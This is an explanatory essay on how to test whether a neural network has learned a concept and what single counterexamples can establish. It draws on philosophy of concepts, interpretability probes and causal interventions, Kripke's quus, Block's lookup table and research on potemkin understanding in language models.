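# Testing whether a neural network has learned a concept, and what a single counterexample can settle

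## Networks, concepts and kinds of claim

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into answers by doing arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training changes these numbers little by little until the program's answers on a collection of examples are mostly right. Researchers often then say that the network has learned a concept. For example, they might say that a Go program has learned what a liberty is (an empty point next to a group of stones), that an image model has learned what a cat's face is, or that a language model has learned what makes a poem a haiku.

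People use descriptions such as "the network has learned squares" to predict what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. A child who knows what a square is will recognise a square of any size, and people may expect the same of a network that is said to have learned squares. Researchers test that expectation by giving the network questions and hard cases, and by reading or altering the numbers it computes along the way. Both kinds of test require a more definite claim than "the network has learned concept C".

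### Units, layers and directions

The smallest part of a network is a unit, which many authors call a neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. With two inputs x₁ and x₂ this gives

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the constant, and f might, for instance, replace every negative number by zero. The result a is the unit's activation. With weights 2 and −1 and b = 0, inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and so an activation of 0.

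Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input (in an image, the brightness of each pixel), later layers work on activations from the layers before them, and the last layer produces the answer. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations differ from input to input, so a researcher who wants to know how a network handled a particular picture looks at the activations.

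In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) describes training as a process in which a learning algorithm uses the errors in the network's predictions to shift the weights in whatever direction should make those errors smaller. The algorithm works only on the errors, without referring to concepts such as squares, cats or liberties, and any weights that make the errors small enough will do.

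A single unit need not line up with anything a person would name. Suppose that a layer has only two units, and that four pictures produce these (made-up) activations:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − Unit 2 | Unit 1 + Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large square | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Small square | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Large triangle | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Small triangle | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

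No cut-off on unit 1 separates the squares (4 and 2) from the triangles (3 and 1), and no cut-off on unit 2 does either. The difference between the two units separates them perfectly, and their sum separates large from small. Each of these weighted combinations is called a direction because the pair of activations can be drawn as a point on a plane and the weights, such as (1, −1) for the difference, as an arrow. The combination measures how far the point lies along the arrow, up to a fixed scale. In a layer of a thousand units, a direction is a list of a thousand weights, and the weighted sum is calculated the same way.

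*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, describes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a direction in the network's activations. The value along that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. A small classifier called a probe can find a direction like (1, −1), but to show that the rest of the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see how the answer changes.

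### Corners or area

In the most minimal sense, a concept is what lets a thinker or system treat different things as the same kind and use that grouping in further judgements. Freiesleben describes what concepts do without entering the dispute over what they are. On his account, a concept applies to some objects and not to others, and whoever has learned it can use it to carry out certain tasks. For Barez and colleagues, who require less, a concept need only be a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Philosophers have proposed more demanding conditions, but even the minimal notion requires more than sorting examples well.

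Imagine a network trained to tell squares from triangles. Every training picture shows one white shape on black, in a random position. The squares all have sides of 10 pixels and an area of 100, while the triangles all have a base and height of 10 and an area of 50. After training, the network correctly labels every training picture and a fresh batch made by the same program. It could do this by counting corners, answering "square" for four and "triangle" for three. It could also measure the filled area and answer "square" whenever it exceeds 75. Both rules give the same answers on all of these pictures.

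A network that measures area and a network that counts corners disagree once the sizes of the shapes change. The network that measures area will label a square with sides of 6 pixels "triangle", because its area is only 36, and a triangle with a base and height of 20 pixels "square", because its area is 200. The network that counts corners gets both right, but it wrongly labels a long thin rectangle "square" because the rectangle has four corners.

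Philosophers call the things that fall under a concept its extension. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that networks train on only part of an extension, the labelled examples, whereas the people who labelled them also knew what the word meant. The examples alone do not determine the meaning. Here "square", "four-cornered" and "larger than 75 pixels" all apply to the same half of the training pictures.

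Real networks can also fit their training data without learning the intended concept. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when they moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location.

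Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) describe a case even closer to the invented one in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*. In earlier experiments, networks trained to tell squares from circles had consistently labelled a square "circle" when its sides consisted of small curved pieces, and a circle "square" when it consisted of small corners. Those networks seem to have relied on how edges look close up. Baker and colleagues argue that squareness lies in how the parts are arranged, whatever the parts are made of. Their networks were older image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems would do with the same pictures.

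### Three kinds of claim, and what contradicts them

A counterexample is one case that conflicts with a stated claim. The 6-pixel square with the label "triangle" is a counterexample to some claims about networks and squares but not to others.

| Kind of claim | Example | One observation that would contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim about one network | "This network has learned *square*" | A square, within the stated range, that the network labels "triangle" |
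| Existence claim | "Some network has learned *square*" | None |
| Universal claim | "No network can learn *square*" | A network that has learned *square* |

Read strictly, the claim that a particular network has learned a concept means that the network labels every picture in some range correctly. This is a universal claim about pictures rather than networks. One wrong label contradicts it, but correct labels prove it only if the range is small enough for someone to test every picture.

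No single failure can refute the existence claim, because some other network may have learned *square*. Even a thousand failed networks would only give reason to doubt the claim, not contradict it. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, whose design makes it treat all parts of an image alike, could not have taken the location shortcut that made their simpler network fail.

Refuting an existence claim requires ruling out every member of the class. Ten networks can be tested one by one, but an unlimited class requires a general argument. For example, suppose a network's only input is the filled area of a shape. A square and a triangle that each have an area of 100 give the network the same input, so it must give both shapes the same answer. No network of this kind can therefore learn *square*, however long it is trained. Barez and colleagues trace this kind of work back to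 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1969 studied which functions particular network designs could represent. Their results helped bring on a temporary decline in neural-network research, although limits on particular designs do not apply to networks in general.

Without such a restriction on the class, a single network that has learned *square* would refute the claim that "no network can learn *square*". Right answers alone don't show that a network has learned the concept, since the area-measuring network gives thousands of right answers about squares. Anyone who offers a network as the counterexample must first establish that it has learned *square*, and the refutation is only as certain as that claim. Failures by existing networks give little support to the claim that no network can learn *square*, because "can" also covers networks that nobody has built.

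The claim that a network "can learn" a concept may mean that some setting of its weights would compute the concept, or that training will find such a setting. Freiesleben cites a theorem that a network with one layer between input and output, given enough units, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that any training procedure will find them.

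Researchers in this field make both universal and existence claims. The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that directions are the best representation of all concepts, and a weak version, that directions represent some concepts. Barez and colleagues list several studies of representations that do not fit a linear account, which count against the strong version but not the weak one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formulates a bolder thesis, that all neural systems develop the same concepts at sufficient scale, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. One large network without the shared concepts should be a counterexample, but until someone specifies what scale is sufficient, a defender can reply that the network was too small.

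### What "has learned" leaves open

A claim about one network can be defended in the same way. Someone who says that the network has learned *square* can dismiss any picture it gets wrong by saying that the claim was never meant to cover it, for example because the square is too small. The claim becomes testable once the person making it specifies which inputs it covers, how reliably the network should classify them correctly and, if the claim is also about how the network does this, what method it should use.

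A network may have learned a concept for some inputs but not others. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but gets stuck when one of them is negative. Her mistakes with negative numbers do not conflict with the claim that she can add positive ones. Baker and colleagues found a similar limit in networks trained on pairs of polygons, one with a dot inside, to report whether the dotted polygon had more sides or fewer. The networks learned the task for polygons with three to five sides, provided that training could change the weights in every layer. They performed at chance on polygons with six to ten sides, while human participants generalized completely to these polygons. The claim that these networks have learned *more sides* is therefore defensible for three to five sides but false for six to ten.

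The range also includes how the question is asked. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen models that accept both text and images. Every model's language component answered correctly every time when asked in text how many sides each regular polygon from triangle to octagon has. The models did far worse with pictures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named heptagons correctly in 92% of cases but counted their sides correctly in 58%. Rudman and colleagues took the failures as a sign that the models had not learned the concept of "sides". Yet GPT-4o's accuracy on irregular polygons rose from 7% to 93% when the prompt directed it to letters or numbers marked on the figure. This makes it harder to say simply that the model has not learned the concept, but it does not establish that it has, since the model may be counting labels instead of sides.

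More recent models show the same sensitivity. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 200 scenes full of shapes and asked them to count the shapes of one kind. Printing a number on each shape, and changing nothing else, raised accuracy by 6 to 17.5 percentage points. On their account, a model may recognise every triangle and still lose track of which ones it has already counted. A wrong total would then be a counterexample to the claim that the model counts triangles reliably in unmarked scenes, but not to the claim that it can recognise a triangle.

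A single error cannot refute the claim that a classifier is usually right. Suppose the claim is that the square classifier labels at least 95% of the pictures in its range correctly. One mislabelled square is consistent with this, because a network with exactly 95% accuracy would make five errors in a hundred on average. Ten errors in twenty randomly drawn pictures would be strong evidence against the claim, since a network with 95% accuracy would make ten or more errors in fewer than one in ten million such samples. But this is a statistical argument from many cases, and none of the ten pictures is a counterexample by itself.

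A claim about how a network reaches its answers can be false even when the answers are right. Suppose someone claims that the classifier works by counting corners. Cutting the tip off one of the training triangles leaves a figure with four corners and an area of about 48, which a network that counts corners must label "square". If the network labels it "triangle", the claim is false, even though most people would probably choose the same label if those were the only two options.

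## What it takes to have a concept

How much an error counts against a network also depends on what having a concept requires. Someone might mistake a skunk for a cat at dusk, but few people would conclude that they have no concept of a cat. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, use a mix-up of this kind to separate having a concept from perceiving well. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for having a concept, and the skunk mistake counts differently under different conditions.

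### Sorting, combining and correcting

The least demanding condition is reliable discrimination, the ability to tell things that fall under a concept from things that do not. Freiesleben treats this as part of having learned any concept, and he expects relative competence rather than perfection. A child who says "dog" for dogs and almost never for other animals meets the condition, but one who says it for every four-legged animal does not. Reliable discrimination is too easy to achieve to be sufficient on its own. A smoke alarm tells smoky air from clear air, and the invented network that measured area labelled every training picture of a square correctly without using corners.

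In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that thinkers must be able to recombine their concepts, a requirement he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the square is red and that the triangle is blue must also be able to think that the square is blue. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as a number being asleep. An alarm panel with one lamp for "front door open" and another for "back window broken" fails the constraint because no lamp stands for a broken front door. It would fail even if it never gave a false alarm, because the constraint doesn't concern accuracy.

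A single combination that a thinker cannot form violates the generality constraint, but an observer will have trouble finding one. A person who has never thought that the square is blue may have had no occasion to. Someone who wrongly believes that the square is blue has formed the thought, so the mistake is evidence that the person meets the constraint.

Colin Allen, who writes on animal minds, gave errors an even larger role in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). On his proposal, an observer may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X if it does three things:

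- it systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs;
- it can detect some of its own errors in doing so;
- it can learn to discriminate better as a result.

A monkey that bites into a wax grape, drops it, and later learns to leave wax grapes alone would meet all three conditions. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast meets only the discrimination condition, because nothing in the alarm registers that there was no fire. An image classifier that labels each picture once and never checks the label also meets only that condition. Its weights did change in response to errors during training, but the training procedure detected those errors, not the network. Allen offered his conditions as good grounds for crediting an animal with a concept, not as the only possible grounds, so an animal that fails them may still have the concept.

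A related condition is that a concept can be misapplied. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that there must be a difference between correct and incorrect applications, and that this difference must not depend merely on what seems correct to the person using the concept. The concept of a cat meets this condition, because the person at dusk wrongly applied it to a skunk. Smoke does not meet it, because smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of "information", a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something always meant carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

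Philosophers disagree about where the standard of correctness comes from. Some think it is enough that other people can judge an application right or wrong. Others think it comes from functions, so an internal state whose function is to mark cats is in error when a skunk activates it. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models plausibly meet the condition on either view. People judge the models' outputs during and after training, and training is a form of selection that can give internal states functions, much as natural selection does for organs.

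The square network shows that the history of training does not always determine by itself what a state's function is. In the training pictures, the squares are exactly the shapes with areas above 75 pixels, so training would favour a state that marks squares and a state that marks large areas equally. When the network labels the 6-pixel square "triangle", it has made an error if the state's function is to mark squares, but the state has worked correctly if its function is to mark large areas.

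### Fodor's conditions as tests for networks

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who held that thought has a structure like that of language, set out five conditions in *Concepts* (1998). Lovering and Pavlick quote them as follows, in slightly longer form:

1. Concepts are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects.
2. They apply to things in the world.
3. They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a complex thought gets its content from its parts.
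4. People learn quite a lot of them.
5. They are public, so that two people can have the very same concept.

An ordinary speaker's concept BROWN meets the condition about constituents, because it combines with COW to give BROWN COW, whose content follows from its parts. A prototype, a mental summary of the typical case, does not meet this condition. Fodor argued that the prototypes of BROWN and COW do not combine into the prototype of BROWN COW (reported in Rule and Piantadosi, 2025, *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*).

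Lovering and Pavlick borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where it means a small check that one part of a program behaves as specified. They generated pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. Each class had 1,000 training pictures.

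Lovering and Pavlick tested five image models. Three had already been trained on large collections of other images, and the researchers left those models' weights unchanged. They trained the other two only on the new pictures. For every model, some linear probes on the final activations predicted the class name, while others detected a constituent such as "oval" or "vertical".

Two of the tests also required removing a constituent from the activations. To do this, Lovering and Pavlick found the direction that best separated, say, the layouts, and flattened the activations along it. In the earlier table of made-up activations, the direction (1, −1) separated squares from triangles. Flattening along it turns the large square's activations (4, 3) and the large triangle's (3, 4) into the same pair, (3.5, 3.5). Both small shapes become (1.5, 1.5). The activations no longer distinguish squares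 from triangles, but they still distinguish large shapes from small ones.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Name new pictures correctly when only one property differs between them | About 98% correct |
| Token of type | Encode "vertical" in the same way in every class, so that a detector that learned it from some classes works on others | About 75% correct in the harder version, better in the easier one |
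| Modular | Keep the other constituents detectable when one is removed | Largely passed |
| Causal | Lose the ability to make exactly those distinctions that depend on the removed constituent | All five models failed |

For the grounded test, Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 sets of positions and sizes and rendered each set in all 18 combinations, so that two pictures could differ in shape, for example, while everything else stayed as constant as possible. They also made training harder by giving each class its own colour. When 99% of the training pictures had the matching colour, the models that had learned from other images still named 75% of the new pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Lovering and Pavlick argue that the drop from 98% does not show that the models lack concepts, since even a program with explicit symbols could learn to rely on colour if colour predicted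 the class so well.

Accuracy at naming is also a poor standard for having a concept because the networks would meet a pass mark of 98%, while people in one study would not. Lovering and Pavlick gave 150 people three examples of each class and had them label new pictures. The majority's label matched the intended one only 63% of the time, largely because people had trouble seeing whether an outline was clean or fuzzy.

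The token-of-type test comes closest to Evans's generality constraint. In its harder version, a detector was trained to recognize "vertical" in a single class, such as one with ovals, then tested on classes with rectangles or polygons. These detectors did worse than those trained on many classes, but far better than the 33% expected from guessing layouts. Success on unfamiliar combinations suggests that the network encodes "vertical" in much the same way whatever the shape.

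The models failed the causal test. A blick differs from a slup only in layout, and from a dax only in shape. Once Lovering and Pavlick removed the layout, a model should have confused blicks with slups while still telling blicks from daxes. Instead, its accuracy on layout stayed far above chance. When they removed further directions, accuracy fell for all the constituents, including those they had meant to preserve.

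One explanation is that the detector finds "horizontal" in one part of the activations while the class name depends on another. For example, the network might encode "horizontal oval" as a single item alongside "horizontal" and "oval". The detectors would then work, but removing "horizontal" would leave the combined item in place. Lovering and Pavlick looked for a link between constituents and class names in earlier layers too. Most models made about as many naming errors as one would expect if they built the names from the constituents. But on individual pictures the errors mostly didn't match until the final layer, and Lovering and Pavlick consider the result inconclusive.

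The other explanation is that the removal did not work. The procedure removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and it was applied only to the models' final activations. The results don't settle which explanation is right. Each test covers both the network and the tools used to study it, so a network could fail with one removal procedure and pass with a better one.

Lovering and Pavlick say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's conditions. The tests are insufficient partly because the classes are simple lists of properties. "Horizontal and oval" means the same as "oval and horizontal", but "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have different meanings despite having the same parts. A network could pass all four tests and still be unable to represent that difference. If passing a test is necessary, a single clear failure should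 show that a network does not meet Fodor's conditions. The failure on the causal test is not clear enough to show this, because the removal procedure may have caused it.

### When an internal state represents something

Harding's *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three conditions that, like the causal test, concern a state inside a network. Under these conditions, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) both discuss these conditions.

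Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". If a probe can tell from the model's activations that the subject is plural, the activations carry that information. If a researcher changes the activations to the pattern for a singular subject and the model switches from "are" to "is", that is evidence the model uses the information. If the word "cabinet" sometimes pushes the activations into the singular pattern and the model writes "is", the activations have misrepresented the subject's number. In Lovering and Pavlick's experiment, the detectors showed that the activations carried information about layout, but the failed causal test did not establish that the class names depended on what the detectors had found.

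Not everyone accepts the condition about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither explains anything alone, so a list of criteria for recognising representations can omit the condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* finds it redundant for its own purposes. But the condition does matter for counterexamples, because without it no case could count as an error. If a state became active for cats and for one skunk at dusk, someone could say that it represents "cat or skunk at dusk".

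Freiesleben gives two conditions for representing a concept, similar to Harding's first two. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He uses these conditions to examine a story that he finds widespread among machine-learning researchers and breaks down into three assumptions.

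The first assumption is that networks work well. Freiesleben accepts it because of their practical record, although theory does not yet guarantee it. He finds strong evidence that their predictions are close to the best possible when new data resemble the training data.

Freiesleben finds evidence for and against the assumption that networks learn human concepts. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a network trained on one task for another, with excellent results. This would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first set of data. But noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda "gibbon". Freiesleben reasons that such attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts. The panda is therefore a counterexample to that claim, but not to the weaker claim that the network has learned some human concepts. This mistake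 also differs from taking a skunk for a cat in poor light, which people do too. The noise misleads only the network, presumably because the network relies on features that people do not use. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

Freiesleben is most sceptical of the assumption that single units represent human concepts. In one influential study, researchers matched a unit to a concept if the area where the unit was active and the area people had marked as showing the concept overlapped by as little as 4% of their combined extent. By that standard, one network had up to 37 units for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. So the units often only weakly met the condition about becoming active, and mostly failed the one about the concept's role.

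Those results leave open whether networks encode concepts in directions that run across many units. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models do, and call such directions features. A feature resembles a concept mainly because it unifies different presentations of the same thing. One feature for eyes activates for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in the typed face ":)", and for lines of code that draw eyes.

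Beckmann and Queloz do not count every such direction as a concept. A feature should be sensitive, becoming active when its object is present, and specific, reaching its highest activations only then. A feature that is merely sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge might stand for bridges or landmarks in general. A feature should also causally affect what the model does, as one for the Golden Gate Bridge did in one of Anthropic's models. Features can also be connected in the way concepts are. Someone who has the concept of a bachelor connects it with being unmarried, and Beckmann and Queloz hold that a layer of the network can link a "cat" feature to features for mammals and fur.

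A language model learns a feature because some distinction helps it predict the next piece of text, and Beckmann and Queloz expect some of these distinctions not to match human concepts. Some features, such as one for refusing to answer, concern the writing of text itself. Researchers also dispute how reliably the main method for finding features, a second network called a sparse autoencoder, recovers what the model uses.

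A model that has a feature may not always rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small language model that learned to continue games of Othello, a board game, and tracked the board in its activations. Near the end of a game it seemed to rely less on this record, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough. They regard this mix of parallel mechanisms as a difference from human thinking. The mix also makes single answers harder to interpret. If the model makes an illegal move near the end, the error may come from a rule of thumb and reveal little about its record of the board. A legal move at that stage is equally weak evidence that the model used the record.

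### Having a concept by degrees

Fodor assumed that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. He argued in 1981 that nearly all concepts with a word of their own are innate, and in 2008 that people cannot learn any concept at all, which is hard to square with his condition that people learn quite a lot of them. Rule and Piantadosi think that the all-or-nothing assumption is part of what went wrong. People can form an enormous range of concepts, they argue, and forming one in particular takes information to select it from the rest. Some of this information is already in the learner and some has to come from the environment, so possession is a matter of degree. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options:

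degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the information the learner still has to extract from the environment to form c. If specifying a concept takes 10 bits and the environment supplies 4, the learner must have supplied the other 6.

Rule and Piantadosi explain the measure with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. Every program has a full keyboard, so a user can produce the book with any of them. Some programs also have unlabelled buttons that insert a whole sentence or chapter, and the user has to press them in the right order.

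| Program | Bits the user must supply | Share already in the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard only | About 587,000 | Almost none |
| One button for each of the 4,850 sentences | About 52,400 | 91% |
| One button for each of the 19 chapters | About 57 | Over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | Almost none | Almost all |

The 57 bits come from the number of orders in which someone can press 19 buttons once each, which is 19 × 18 × 17 × ... × 1, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ (roughly 2⁵⁷). For the sentences, Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and a share of 94%, but 36,316 is a natural logarithm. The table uses base 2 throughout because bits require it.

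The same reasoning applies to concepts, although Rule and Piantadosi do not claim that concepts are strings of text. A learner who starts from the simplest possible operations needs almost all the information in CARBURETOR from outside, for instance from a class on car repair, and so has almost none of the concept. Someone who is already thinking about a carburetor needs no more information. The measure can also be negative, which Rule and Piantadosi call anti-possession. For example, people tend to picture space and time as Newton did, so they may need more information to learn relativity than it takes to specify the theory.

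Their examples make a good case that possession can come in degrees, but the measure is hard to apply to a network. T(c) depends partly on the language used to describe the concept. They suggest estimating R(c) from the number of examples a learner needs and how much information each provides, but their worked figures are for texts, not concepts. The measure also leaves out much of what other philosophers care about. By this measure, a program with one button for the whole book possesses almost all of *The Hobbit*, yet it cannot tell a hobbit from a dwarf, recombine the two ideas or notice a mistake.

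A single error shows the difference between strict and graded conditions most clearly. Suppose a network labels 999 of 1,000 test pictures correctly but labels one small, clear square "triangle". That error defeats the strict claim that the network has learned *square*, but it only lowers accuracy to 99.9%. It does not affect whether the network can recombine *square* with other concepts, as Evans required. For Allen, it would matter whether the network could detect the error and learn from it.

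On Rule and Piantadosi's measure, the effect of the error depends on its cause. Suppose that specifying *square* takes 20 bits and that the network had seemed to have all 20. The error might show that the network has only narrowed the possibilities to eight equally likely rules, one of which is the rule for squares. Choosing among eight options takes three bits, because 2³ = 8, so the network's degree of possession is 17 bits instead of 20. If a temporary fault in the computer caused the error, the estimate should stay at 20.

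If a network must have at least 18 of the 20 bits to have the concept *square*, then this network, which is missing three, does not have it. Without such a threshold, almost no error could refute the claim that the network has *square* "to some degree".

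## What correct answers show

The hypothetical network that measured area classified all its training pictures correctly without having learned the concept *square*. Any finite set of correct answers fits more than one rule, so a tester who concludes that a network has learned one of these rules needs reasons to reject the others.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. All of this person's answers fit addition. They also fit a rule that Kripke called "quus":

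x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

A tester could ask about all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, receive the right sum every time, and still not know which rule the person was using. Answering 58 for 57 plus 1 would rule out quus, but not a similar rule whose exceptions begin at 58.

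Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition rather than quus. One reply is that the person is disposed to answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and that dispositions alone do not determine which answers are mistakes. A tester has the more modest problem of predicting the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

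Correct answers on part of a finite range still don't settle which rule a network has learned. Suppose a range contains 1,000 pictures and a network has labelled 990 of them correctly as "square" or "not square". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the other ten, so 1,024 rules fit the network's answers so far, and only one of them labels every picture correctly. People ignore most such rules because they seem arbitrary. This is usually safe when judging other people, who rarely follow such rules, but it is less safe with a network, because training may produce a rule that a person would not think of.

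### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The judge gets sensible replies for the whole hour, but the machine only looks them up. Block held that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers.

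The machine is a counterexample to the claim that anything that converses sensibly understands what it is talking about. Nobody could build it. If a judge had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, ten turns would allow 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ sequences, and a computer storing a trillion per second would need about 32 billion years to store them all. But the machine is still a counterexample if the claim is about what understanding is, because such a claim has to hold for imaginary machines too.

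A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up two gigabytes, far too little to store a table of replies to 10³⁰ questions. If it answers a random sample of those questions well, it must be using something more compact than a complete table. But it could still be using a wrong rule, because a wrong rule can be compact too. Quus, for example, takes only one more line to write down than plus does.

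### Three hundred answers without a mistake

Whatever rule a system follows, a clean record limits how often it can be failing, provided that the tester drew the questions at random from the range that matters. If the system fails on a share p of that range, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

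(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and from the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 questions without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or about 1%. A system that failed on more than 1% of the range would answer all 300 correctly less than 5% of the time.

A network can have a low overall failure rate and still fail on every input of one type. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 shows a very small square, and that the network gets all of these wrong and all other pictures right. A random sample of 300 pictures has a 0.999³⁰⁰ chance, or about 74%, of containing no very small squares, and the network would then get a perfect score. A tester would need about 3,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

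Someone who chooses the test pictures deliberately needs only one to expose a network's mistake. Players have similarly beaten strong Go programs by steering games towards ring-shaped groups of stones, which seldom occur in ordinary play.

### Turing's oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed that a judge question a machine through typed messages. He compared this to an oral examination, in which the examiner can choose questions to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

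In Turing's example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day rather than a special one.

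A machine that relied on metre alone would accept "winter", which spoils the comparison, and one that relied only on pleasant associations would accept "spring", which spoils the metre. The Christmas question tests whether the machine can defend its objection to "winter" against an apparent exception. A machine with only a stored sonnet and commentary would have no answer unless its programmers had foreseen the question.

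Block's table would pass, because it also contains replies to the follow-up questions. But each further question multiplies the number of entries the table needs, so stored answers become a less plausible explanation as the examination goes on. Turing's questions are now a poor test, because his dialogue is so well known that a language model may have been trained on the answers.

### Keystone sets

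Written exams also rely on a few well-chosen questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to explain why this works for people and when it would fail for language models. They take a concept to be a set of rules that describe objects, such as the rules that make a poem a haiku. Their framework has these parts:

- X is the set of all strings of text relevant to the concept, such as poems that might be haikus or sentences that might define one.
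- An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string in X that it counts as valid and 0 to every other. The correct interpretation is f*.
- Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have.
- A keystone set S is a smallest set of strings such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S agrees with it everywhere.

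Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some believe the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others believe any three-line poem is a haiku. The last row of this invented table adds a mistake that no person makes.

| Interpretation | Poem A: 5-7-5, about rain | Poem B: 5-8-5, about rain | Poem C: 5-7-5, about snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
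| Human mistake: 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Human mistake: any three lines | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| Model mistake: 5-7-5, but never about snow | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

Poem B is a keystone set by itself, because every person who misunderstands haikus misjudges it. A model that follows the rule about snow judges it correctly but still misunderstands haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. Each string the model misjudges, such as poem C, is a potemkin. The rule about snow is like quus. Keystone sets are possible for people only because people do not follow such rules.

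A keystone set is therefore a valid test for models if Fₗ = Fₕ, or if models have only some of the human misunderstandings and no others. If even one model passes the set but misunderstands the concept, the set is not a valid test for models in general, though it remains valid for people.

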